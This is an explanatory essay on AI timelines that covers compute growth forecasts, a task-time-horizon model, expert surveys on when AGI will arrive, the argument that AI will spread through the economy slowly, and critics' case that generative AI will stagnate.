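The physical build-out has so far kept up with the 2024 estimate. The largest training run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 25 times GPT-4's compute, based on Epoch AI's figures. Companies publish little about their newer models, so larger runs may have taken place since. To reach 10,000 times GPT-4's compute by the end of 2030, training runs would have to grow about threefold a year from Grok 4, well below the recent rate of fivefold.

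The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. On that trend, a site would reach the necessary 20 million in early 2029. Known plans are somewhat slower. Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million by January 2028, when the trend implies more than five million.

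The global chip supply is also on course. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and the total tripled during that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Two more years of growth at that rate would take the total well past 100 million.

Growth in new capacity has already slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since. The leading developers have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic had perhaps a combined 15–20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, their share would reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that they could grow only as fast as the industry. To keep quadrupling, they would need worldwide spending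 on AI chips and data centres, already close to $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually.

### Why growth may slow after 2028

Todd expects the slowdown to start with the supply of chipmaking machines. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Even at full capacity, it might support growth in world chip production of only 20% a year from 2029. If chips also improved by 30% a year, compute would grow by about 50% a year, compared with three- to fivefold a year recently. Progress that used to take two years would then take three to five. If companies also ran out of new researchers to hire, it might take five to seven.

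Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* also predicts a slowdown, because investors want to see returns before they pay for the next step, and larger steps take longer. A company can rent a small amount of compute within days, but tens of thousands of chips take about half a year to buy, a data centre takes one to two years to build, and a new chip factory takes four to five. On average, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. If the 2025 trend continued, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but these delays push the date back to about 2035.

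This calculation assumes that investors wait for results, but recently they have waited less. It used a growth rate of 2.2-fold a year for OpenAI's compute. By November 2026, OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The slowdown may still come, but it had not reached these two companies a year after the forecast. Part of the spending now depends on borrowing, which adds a financial risk to the physical ones.

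There are possible outcomes between AGI by 2030 and a marked slowdown. Todd gives roughly 40% to transformative AI within the next few years, 30% to a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% to everything else, and warns that these figures can easily move by 25 percentage points. Todd argues that a breakthrough is most likely while compute and staff are growing fastest, so it is less likely in any given year after the slowdown than in the years before it. If AI earned trillions of dollars, companies could pay several times today's price for electricity and finance many more chip factories, which would delay the slowdown.

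A forecast of inputs is little help in predicting when a particular ability will arrive. In 2025 Epoch AI wrote that larger models had not yet improved much at some tasks, such as proving a substantial new theorem without help. A year later, AI systems were proving such theorems unaided. Epoch AI presents its extrapolations as a minimum and declines to use them to predict a date for AGI.

### How slower compute would affect the task time horizon

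In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) calculate how a slowdown in compute growth would affect the task time horizon. They start by observing that both the task time horizon and OpenAI's research compute grew at steady exponential rates up to 2025. Their argument has four steps, in which Y is the task time horizon, C is training compute, E is the compute used for experiments, and A is algorithmic efficiency.

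1. The task time horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, through a power law: Y ∝ (A × C)^γ. It follows that growth of Y = γ × (growth of A + growth of C).
2. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and each improvement is harder to find than the last: growth of A ∝ E^λ / A^β.
3. That growth rate is steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. Then growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.
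4. If companies divide their compute between training and experiments in stable proportions, C and E grow at the same rate, g. Therefore growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

Since γ, λ and β are constants, halving g, the exponential growth rate of compute, also halves the exponential growth rate of the task time horizon. Halving an exponential rate turns fourfold growth a year into twofold, or ninefold into threefold. With the paper's estimates of 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, the time horizon doubles every 6.8 months if compute grows fourfold a year, and every 13.6 months if it grows twofold.

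The paper applies this result to OpenAI's spending forecasts, which imply that compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. AI would then complete month-long tasks at 50% success in 2033, compared with 2029 under simple extrapolation. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows.

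The power law is the most directly tested assumption. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. The power law fitted well over about four orders of magnitude in compute, though gains tailed off slightly for the largest models. If that flattening is real, the delays get longer, from two years to seven for week-long tasks at 50% success.

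The assumption that past trends were steady has held up less well. Since 2024 the task time horizon has doubled about every four months, while training compute has kept growing at about the same rate as before, so the ratio between the two growth rates has changed. The proportional rule could still hold with a larger constant, but the forecast dates would change a lot. 80,000 Hours puts the 50% task time horizon at over 16 hours in September 2026. Reaching a working month, or about 167 hours, would take about 3.4 more doublings. At four months each, AI would get there in late 2027, before the slowdown in the paper's scenario begins, so the slowdown would not delay that milestone. The model is more useful for judging how a slowdown would affect later milestones than for its published dates.

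### Whether algorithms can improve without more compute

Better algorithms could, however, make up for a shortage of chips. Todd notes that the compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen tenfold every two years, or about threefold a year. If that continued while training compute stayed flat, effective compute would still about triple each year.

Better algorithms may not fully make up for a slowdown in compute, because finding them takes compute too. Researchers have to test their ideas, often at large scale, and Whitfill and colleagues assume in one calculation that training accounts for only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. In their model, if the compute for experiments stops growing, algorithms keep improving, but ever more slowly. Including human researchers makes little difference. If staff numbers kept growing by 60% a year, halving compute growth would cut the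 growth of the task time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also judged in an earlier report that efficiency gains were unlikely to fully offset a compute slowdown.

Epoch AI adds that the most valuable new algorithms tend to be those that let developers make good use of more compute. Reasoning models are an example, since the reinforcement learning behind them began to work only once the underlying models were large enough. But reasoning models also support the objection, because a change of method sped up progress while training compute kept growing at the same rate, and another change could do the same.

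Compute and algorithms have improved together throughout the period for which there are good data, so nobody has yet seen how fast algorithms improve when compute is flat. The reply rules out the assumption that algorithmic progress would continue unchanged, but the figure of 45% is a rough calculation from one company's data. It also leaves out AI systems that do research themselves, which could add to the research workforce much faster than hiring does.

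### Which past to extrapolate

The task time horizon doubled about every seven months before 2024 and has doubled about every four months since. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time, from November 2026, is 3.6 months. The table starts from September 2026, when AI could complete three-hour tasks with 80% success, and assumes that the 80% time horizon doubles as fast as the 50% time horizon.

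| Doubling time | Month-long tasks at 80% success | Year-long tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Early 2030 | Early 2032 |
| 4 months | August 2028 | Late 2029 |
| 3.6 months | June 2028 | July 2029 |

Whether the figure is 3.6 or four months hardly matters, but seven months instead of four would delay the date when AI can do year-long tasks by more than two years, from before the likely compute slowdown has had much effect to well into it.

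Epoch AI found a speed-up in programming and mathematics by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of four data series and checking how well each predicted the later part. On three measures (its own capabilities index, METR's task time horizon and a combined mathematics score), two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models, predicted best. For the task time horizon, a straight line means exponential growth. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. Several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the study establishes a speed-up but not its exact rate.

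The fourth measure, a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not been training models for those conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

The recent trend has a known cause, the rapid growth of reinforcement learning, which is a good reason to use it for the next year or two but not to extend it much further. In 2024 reinforcement learning used a tiny share of training compute, so companies could increase it very quickly. It now uses more than half, as 80,000 Hours points out, and can grow only about as fast as total training compute. The latest doubling time shows no slowdown yet, but extending the four-month rate into the 2030s means assuming that compute will keep multiplying or that another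 new method will arrive in time.

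## Forecasts beyond a decade: expert surveys and the case for slow change

Surveyed experts typically put human-level AI around the middle of the century, decades later than dates extrapolated from recent trends. Some researchers also argue that even very capable AI would need decades to change the economy. The survey forecasts are mostly about when AI could do human work, while this argument is mainly about how long firms and institutions would take to use it, though people often cite the two together as one case for slow change.

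### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, surveys a standing panel about AI every month. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Members of the public answer the same questions. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

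In April and May 2026 the institute asked panellists about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. Panellists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. They then gave the year in which they expected this agreement, assuming it happened.

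In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave a probability of 80% and a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave a probability of 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The date of 2050 therefore applies only if AGI arrives this century. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't lowers the experts' estimates to about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and the chance passes 50% in about 2057. These figures are rough, since multiplying two medians doesn't give exactly what a typical panellist believes.

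Definitions explain only part of the gap between 2050 and the AI Futures Project's dates. That group thinks AI that matches top experts could arrive before 2028, and this is a higher standard than the 90th percentile. The panel's question also requires commercial release, a cost limit and agreement among panellists, and these conditions might together account for a few years. The AI Futures Project also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, and it made its forecast six months later, after evidence of faster progress at Anthropic.

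A larger part of the disagreement is about how much remains once AI is good at programming. The median expert on the panel expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, about 20 years before AGI. Someone who extrapolates the task time horizon would expect AI to manage year-long software tasks well before the end of those 20 years.

The panel expects AI to have major effects during those 20 years. The institute also asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave a 70% chance that AI would reach level 8 or higher by then, ten years before their median date for AGI.

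### How the wording of a question moves the date

The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the answers that 2,778 of them gave in 2023. Some estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups had to assume that science would continue undisrupted.

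| Survey by AI Impacts | Milestone | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Every task | – | 2060 |
| 2022 | Every occupation | – | 2164 |
| 2023 | Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| 2023 | Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The two dates should be nearly the same, but the 2023 survey's date for occupations is 2116, 69 years after its date for tasks. Sarma and colleagues say the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability, but AI Impacts defines it only by whether the machines could be built. The 2116 date is therefore not a forecast of slow diffusion. A more likely explanation for the gap is that people who think about particular jobs notice difficulties that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind.

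Forecasts also depend, to a smaller extent, on whether respondents are asked for a year or a probability. AI Impacts asked some respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a given probability of arriving, such as 50%, and others for the probability that it would arrive by a given year. A consistent person would give matching answers to both questions, but people who assign probabilities to fixed years give answers that imply later dates. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years.

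Analysts then have to turn the answers into a single date. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the analyst fits a continuous curve to each set of three and then combines the curves, and that both steps require judgement. If a respondent's probabilities stop short of 50%, the 50% date comes entirely from the shape of the fitted curve. The method of combining the curves also affects the result. Suppose five researchers put the chance of a milestone by 2050 at 90%, 80%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The mean is 46%, but the median is 30%.

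In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute initially misreported answers to a survey question as probabilities of slow, moderate or rapid progress. The question had asked panellists what share of the panel would later judge progress to have been each of these. A panellist who was certain of moderate progress might still predict that only 60% of colleagues would call it that. After readers pointed out the error, the institute corrected its report and the post announcing the panel, *Introducing LEAP*. The 2026 AGI question also depends on the panel's agreement, but it asks directly for a probability.

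AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024 with more than 1,000 researchers and published the results in 2026. Its *FAQ* describes the surveys' methods as very similar, so the same cautions about wording apply. One long-range forecast already looks far too late. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median respondent expected AI to solve an unsolved problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

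Survey answers also depend on who responds. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2037. For the longest task that AI would complete at that success rate by the end of 2026, all three medians were between 3 and 3.5 hours, so the groups disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve after that.

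### Why capable AI might change the economy slowly

The best-known argument for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed economies gradually and under human control. They expect AI to do the same over decades, because its effects depend on four processes that each have their own speed:

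1. Researchers invent better methods and models. This can happen very quickly.
2. Developers turn the models into products that are reliable enough for a particular use. Self-driving cars performed well in demonstrations many years before companies could offer rides to the public. The companies had to learn about rare situations on real roads, and safety limited how fast they could collect that experience.
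3. People and firms adopt the products, most cautiously where mistakes are costly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In hospital use it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors large numbers of false alarms.
4. Organisations change how they work. Early electric factories often replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old layout, with machines lined up along a central drive shaft. The big gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the floor around the flow of work and retrained their staff.

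Suppose, for illustration, that invention, product development, adoption and reorganisation follow one another and take two, three, eight and 15 years, or 28 in all. If AI made invention and product development ten times as fast, the total would fall only to 23.5 years. AI would also have to halve the time for adoption and reorganisation to bring the total down to 12 years. In reality the processes overlap, but the slow ones still account for most of the delay.

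Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about bottlenecks within jobs. If AI did half the work in a job instantly and people still had to do the rest, each person's output could at most double. They expect much of the remaining human work to be specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, responds to readers who had taken new AI abilities as evidence against the original essay. The essay's thesis allows for rapid invention, but it distinguishes offering a product from getting people to change what they do. OpenAI's figures illustrate the difference. According to its chief executive, Sam Altman, 7% of subscribers to its standard paid plan and fewer than 1% of its free users used a reasoning model on a given day before GPT-5 launched in August 2025. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model almost a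 year earlier.

Two months later, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with members of the AI Futures Project, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides agree that AI will remain a normal technology until someone builds a strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. The argument for slow change therefore applies while AI still needs people to fit it into each workplace, and is a much weaker guide to AI that doesn't need this help.

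*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) added evidence about the second process. It found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, which includes whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. A firm can't safely leave an agent unsupervised if it doesn't know which attempts will fail. Developers have released several generations of models since then, so the finding may no longer hold for the best ones.

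### Economic effects so far

Consumers have taken up generative AI faster than they took up the personal computer or the internet. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that US consumers get about $172 billion a year in value from it beyond what they pay. Researchers can measure productivity gains in narrow tasks, but the evidence for whole economies is early and mixed. The first signs of an effect on employment are among the youngest workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

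Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI (AI100), which convenes a panel of experts every five years, reached a harsher judgement in November 2026. The panel's 12 members found no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or companies' returns, and concluded that AI "is not yet paying its way" (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*). They also think good data and affordable compute are running short, and expect progress to depend more on better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. Their view on compute seems premature, since the largest training runs were still growing about fivefold a year in 2026.

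The AI100 panel does not forecast slow change, though. Smith (2026) reports in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* that, according to the panel's members, few people predicted the progress of the past five years, and the next five should surprise people just as much if the pace continues.

The effects of building AI are easier to see than the effects of using it. Smith reports the AI100 panel's finding that investment in AI infrastructure is propping up parts of the US economy. According to Constantin, the panel also finds that the chipmaker Nvidia accounted for more than 15% of US stock-market gains in 2025. But spending on data centres adds less to GDP when the equipment is imported. If an American company buys a $100 chip from Taiwan, investment rises by $100, but statisticians subtract $100 of imports, so GDP doesn't change.

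The current level of AI use would produce small effects. AI assisted about 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, according to Todd. If it raised output on those tasks by 20%, an assumption chosen for illustration, total output would be about 1.1% higher. Spread over the three years since ChatGPT's launch, that is less than 0.4 percentage points a year. US productivity growth often varies by more than a percentage point from year to year, so economists would struggle to detect an effect this small.

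The lack of a large effect is therefore little help in deciding between the slow view and the fast one, and Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect by now. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, less than 0.1% of world output, but if that tripled every year, it would reach $2.7 trillion by July 2029, or around 2%. The slow view implies that growth will falter well before then, as firms run out of uses that don't require them to reorganise.

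### Whether AI could install itself

Electricity may be a poor guide to AI because electric motors could not redesign factories. Engineers and managers had to do that, and they took decades to learn how. AI agents can already write the software that connects them to a company's systems, and better ones could study how the company works, propose a new process and train the staff. An AI system that could do a whole remote job might need little reorganisation, because it could read the same documents and answer the same emails as the employee it replaced.

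New firms can also avoid the delay, since they have no old process to change. Some of the gains from electricity came from factories built around it from the start. A software company that relies on AI from its first day needs no new building and can take customers from older firms that change more slowly.

The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010). They found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and adopted newer technologies sooner. This trend toward faster adoption weakens any forecast that applies electricity's timetable directly to AI.

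However, several of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe aren't caused by a shortage of clever labour. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years no matter how quickly AI designs it. Regulators need evidence, courts have to settle who is liable for mistakes, and licensed professions can lobby to keep people in charge. Managers may also refuse to hand over work they can't check. More intelligence would help with the paperwork, but it can't replace permission or experience. So the case for slow change is strongest for medicine, law and infrastructure, and weakest for software and online services, where the buyer can test the result and easily undo a mistake.

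Gradual improvement can still be fast. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of how well AI performed over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found broad, steady gains, with few sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will complete most text-based tasks with 88–97% success by 2030. Success here means minimally acceptable work, well below the standard of the 90th-percentile professional in the Forecasting Research Institute's question, and the tasks are ones that suit language models. Even so, the results support the normal-technology view that progress is gradual, but the projected date is much earlier than the decades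 that view expects.

### Whether long dates reflect reasons or habit

The panel's medians of 2047 and 2050 are 21 and 24 years after the survey, which fits forecasters' old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. But habit alone doesn't seem to explain AI Impacts' results. Researchers' date for machines that can do every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, after ChatGPT had reached the public. If they had kept the same distance, the 2023 date would have been 2061.

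The 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations suggests that many respondents had no worked-out view. Someone who had thought through what machines will be able to do, and when, should give similar dates for two nearly identical events. An unrepresentative sample is unlikely to be the problem, since Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. AI researchers may have little practice in forecasting AI, and superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolve much sooner than this one.

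The Forecasting Research Institute's panellists have also revised their views only modestly. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, their average forecast of AI's importance by 2040 rose by 0.20 points among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters, on the ten-point scale. Small revisions are reasonable for people who already expected rapid progress, but the same panels had underestimated short-term gains on several tests.

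The argument about adoption and reorganisation can't justify a late date for AGI, because both surveys are about what AI could do, whether or not firms use it. Anyone arguing for 2050 has to identify abilities that AI will still lack in the 2030s and explain why they will take so long to develop. Reliability is one candidate, and so is judgement in work where results take years to appear.

The expected slowdown in compute growth could also produce a late median, but only if the chance of early arrival were high. For example, if someone gave AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2031, while compute was growing quickly, and a 2% chance in each later year if it hadn't yet arrived, the cumulative chance would pass 50% in 2048, close to the panel's medians. But the panel's experts gave only about a 20% chance by 2039. The typical expert therefore doubts that AGI will arrive soon even while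 compute is still growing fast.

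## The case that generative AI will stagnate

The experts who expect AGI around 2050 mostly expect AI to keep improving in the meantime. A smaller group of researchers and critics thinks generative AI will stall much sooner. They make two claims that people often confuse. The technical claim is that language models have weaknesses that more compute and data won't fix, so progress will plateau. The financial claim is that AI companies can't earn enough to pay for ever larger systems, so progress will end when funding falls. Either could be true without the other. For example, many nineteenth-century railways carried more passengers every year and still bankrupted their builders.

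The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that generative AI's technical failure will cause a financial one. He says language models lack world models, meaning internal representations of how things work and what an action will lead to. Without world models, he argues, they can't be reliable, and without reliability their makers can't earn much.

### What the leading critics expect

Marcus believes AI could someday be a trillion-dollar annual market, but only with a different and more trustworthy kind of AI, perhaps one that combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

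Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has founded a company, AMI Labs, to build world models. In July 2026 he explained why he considers large language models a dead end, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He still held this view in October. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆* (2026), a Chinese news report, he accepts that language models excel at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but says that most real-world information is much harder to predict. A teenager can learn to drive in a few hours of practice, but no company has built a car that can drive itself anywhere.

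Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that current methods will "go some distance and then peter out", and that AI able to learn as well as a person is five to 20 years away. His company was working on an undisclosed new method at the time. Many people read his comments as a forecast of stagnation. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) includes his correction that scaling will keep bringing improvements, but that something important will still be missing.

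In July 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Sutskever's company, SSI, and to increase its computing resources about tenfold, as 余 (2026) reports in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*. Sutskever said that SSI had research worth scaling. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that the company might soon show its first product.

Marcus, LeCun and Sutskever therefore all expect AI to become much more capable through different methods. Their views imply that today's methods will plateau, but AI would not stagnate if a replacement arrived in time. Their claims are also hard to test, because the methods keep changing under the same name. Reasoning models, for example, already differ a good deal from the language models of 2022.

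### The technical reasons

Larger training runs bring diminishing returns. Under the scaling law, ten times the compute cuts prediction error by about 11%. At constant prices, a developer whose last run cost $100 million would pay an extra $900 million for that cut, and one whose last run cost $10 billion would pay an extra $90 billion. Sutskever doubts that even a hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. Marcus goes further, saying in Hoffmann's interview *‘Not on the Best Path’* that language models have reached a "point of diminishing returns". But returns on this measure have diminished from the start, yet models have become far more useful, partly because small cuts in error can bring large gains in ability.

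The scaling law might also fail. Researchers fitted it to past results, and no accepted theory guarantees that it will hold for larger models. A similar trend ended in computer chips. For about three decades, engineers could make transistors smaller and run them faster without making the chip hotter. That stopped in the mid-2000s, and clock speeds have risen only slowly since. But computers kept improving because designers put more processors on each chip. Similarly, a failure of the scaling law could slow progress from larger models, but engineers may find other ways to improve AI.

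Reinforcement learning has become the main source of gains, and these may not extend beyond tasks that a computer can check. Sutskever suspects that companies, without quite intending to, design their training exercises around the public tests they want to do well on. He likens today's models to a student who does well at competitive programming after practising for 10,000 hours, and expects a student who does well after only 100 hours to have the better career. If he is right, test scores overstate what models can do elsewhere.

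This kind of training also gets more expensive as tasks get longer. In the simplest version, a model may take thousands of actions before it receives a single grade, and it learns nothing until then. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever expects developers to give models a similar sense of how an attempt is going, which would make training more efficient. He thinks the deeper problem is poor generalisation, meaning that models are bad at applying what they have learned to new situations.

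Some evidence supports this concern, since the recent speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics. However, Mertens and colleagues found steady gains across thousands of text-based tasks, which suggests that progress is broader than the sceptics imply. Companies can also build exercises for one field after another. If each field needed its own, progress would be slow and expensive but would continue.

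Unreliability matters more as AI systems take on longer tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't repair its mistakes, it will finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it will finish a 100-step task 90% of the time, but a 1,000-step task still only 37% of the time.

The task time horizon gives a rough idea of how much unreliability limits the use of AI. In September 2026 the best models completed 16-hour tasks half the time and three-hour tasks 80% of the time. Fitting the type of curve METR uses to those two points gives 95% success at about 27 minutes and 99% at about four minutes. The far end of a fitted curve is unreliable, so these figures are only illustrative, but a firm that can tolerate one failure in 100 has much less use for AI than the 16-hour figure suggests. The four-minute horizon at 99% success would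 reach about eight hours after seven doublings. If the curve kept its shape and the doubling time stayed at four months, that would take a little over two years, so on this evidence unreliability delays the use of AI but does not prevent it.

Finally, language models do not learn on the job. Their parameters normally stay fixed after training, so after six months of use at a company, a model has no more information about it than on the first day, except for any notes it can read. Sutskever argues that people are useful because they keep learning, and compares the AI he wants to a brilliant 15-year-old who could learn any profession. Notes, longer inputs and frequent new versions partly compensate, but they work better for knowledge that someone can write down than for skills that people acquire by practice. Kokotajlo also considers this limitation serious but thinks AI could automate AI research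 without overcoming it.

### The financial claim

In August 2023, Marcus noted in *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?* that investors were pricing AI companies for trillion-dollar markets, while the industry's revenue was rumoured to be in the hundreds of millions. He allowed that revenue could grow a thousandfold but thought it very speculative to expect this. He soon predicted that AI companies would fight price wars and struggle to make a profit, because they all used similar methods and data and so none could keep a technical lead.

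Three years later, this argument has held up better on profits than on revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic alone reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, at least 100 times the industry's rumoured total in 2023. But Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, points to falling prices and stronger competition, and says that the leading AI companies have never been demonstrably profitable, apart from one subsidised quarter at Anthropic. He concedes that high valuations lasted much longer than he had expected.

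In *AI Is Slowing Down*, the technology critic Ed Zitron (2026) argues that the AI industry needs at least $3 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to survive. Whether this means yearly or cumulative revenue, OpenAI and Anthropic alone could reach it if their combined revenue roughly doubled every year from the July level. That pace would be hard to sustain, but it is slower than their recent growth.

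Zitron says the 190 gigawatts of planned data centres will cost between $9.5 trillion and $15 trillion, but at his own figure of $80–100 billion per gigawatt they would cost $15–19 trillion. At the current spending of close to $1 trillion a year, building them all would take 15 to 19 years. The total therefore reflects how much developers have announced more than what they will have to pay for by 2030.

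Investors have become more doubtful too. In November 2026, a record net 38% of fund managers surveyed by Bank of America said that companies were overinvesting in AI (Stringham, 2026, *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*). On 16 November, after technology shares fell sharply, Marcus wrote in *Game over, man?* (2026) that the bubble seemed to have popped. Three days later, Anthropic went public and ended the day worth about $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*), although Marcus had written that it would be lucky to get $1.5 trillion. The sale shows that investors were still willing to pay for larger systems, but not that those systems will be profitable.

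### How earlier AI winters began

AI research has gone through two long periods of reduced funding and interest, known as AI winters. The first came in the 1970s. A US government committee had concluded in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and funding for machine translation research collapsed. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that methods that worked on toy problems failed on real ones, because the number of possibilities to search grew too quickly. Britain then ended its support for AI research at most universities, and the US military also cut its funding.

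The second winter began in the late 1980s. Companies had bought expert systems, programs that applied thousands of hand-written rules to tasks such as configuring computers. The systems were expensive to maintain and failed on cases their programmers hadn't foreseen. Many ran on specialised machines, and the market for those collapsed in 1987 as ordinary computers caught up.

Both episodes support part of the sceptics' case. Impressive demonstrations led to promises that the systems couldn't meet outside narrow conditions, and funders then withdrew faster than the technology declined. But two cases can't establish that every boom ends this way, and neither earlier industry had nearly as much revenue or as many users as today's. Researchers also kept working on neural networks through the winters, and these networks became the basis of today's AI once enough data and compute were available,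 so the winters didn't show that the ideas of the time were dead ends.

A new AI winter could hurt progress sooner than the old ones did. A researcher in 1975 could carry on with a modest university computer when funding fell, but a leading AI company now needs billions of dollars to develop each new generation of models.

### The supposed wall of 2024 and 2025

Marcus first wrote in 2022 that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, was hitting a wall. He recalled in Fortune (2025) that LeCun, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all mocked the idea. It became respectable in November 2024, when the investor Marc Andreessen suggested that models from different companies were reaching the same limit. In December, Sutskever told a large AI conference that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because there was only one internet to supply training data.

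GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, seemed to confirm the case for stagnation. It was the company's largest model at the time, and developers paid $75 per million tokens of input and $150 per million of output, 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o. Yet in OpenAI's own comparison, *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's only 57% of the time on everyday questions and 63% on professional ones. OpenAI stopped offering the model to developers within months.

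The same announcement contained evidence against a general halt in progress. GPT-4.5 scored 37% on a difficult mathematics competition, up from 9% for GPT-4o. The much cheaper o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored 87%. Larger-scale pretraining still helped, but reinforcement learning and longer inference improved mathematics performance far more per dollar.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Users complained about its rollout, and Marcus told Fortune (2025) that the model was "underwhelming" and that OpenAI had more or less sold it as AGI. His comment was fair about the marketing but weak evidence about scaling, because Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 scored 75% on a test of repairing real software, compared with 38% for GPT-4.5, and cost developers a fifteenth as much per output token.

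The task time horizon didn't show a slowdown either. Between the releases of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August, it doubled about every 3.8 months, close to the rate METR measured in late 2026. People who judged progress by talking to the new chatbot saw little change, because the gains were mostly in long technical tasks.

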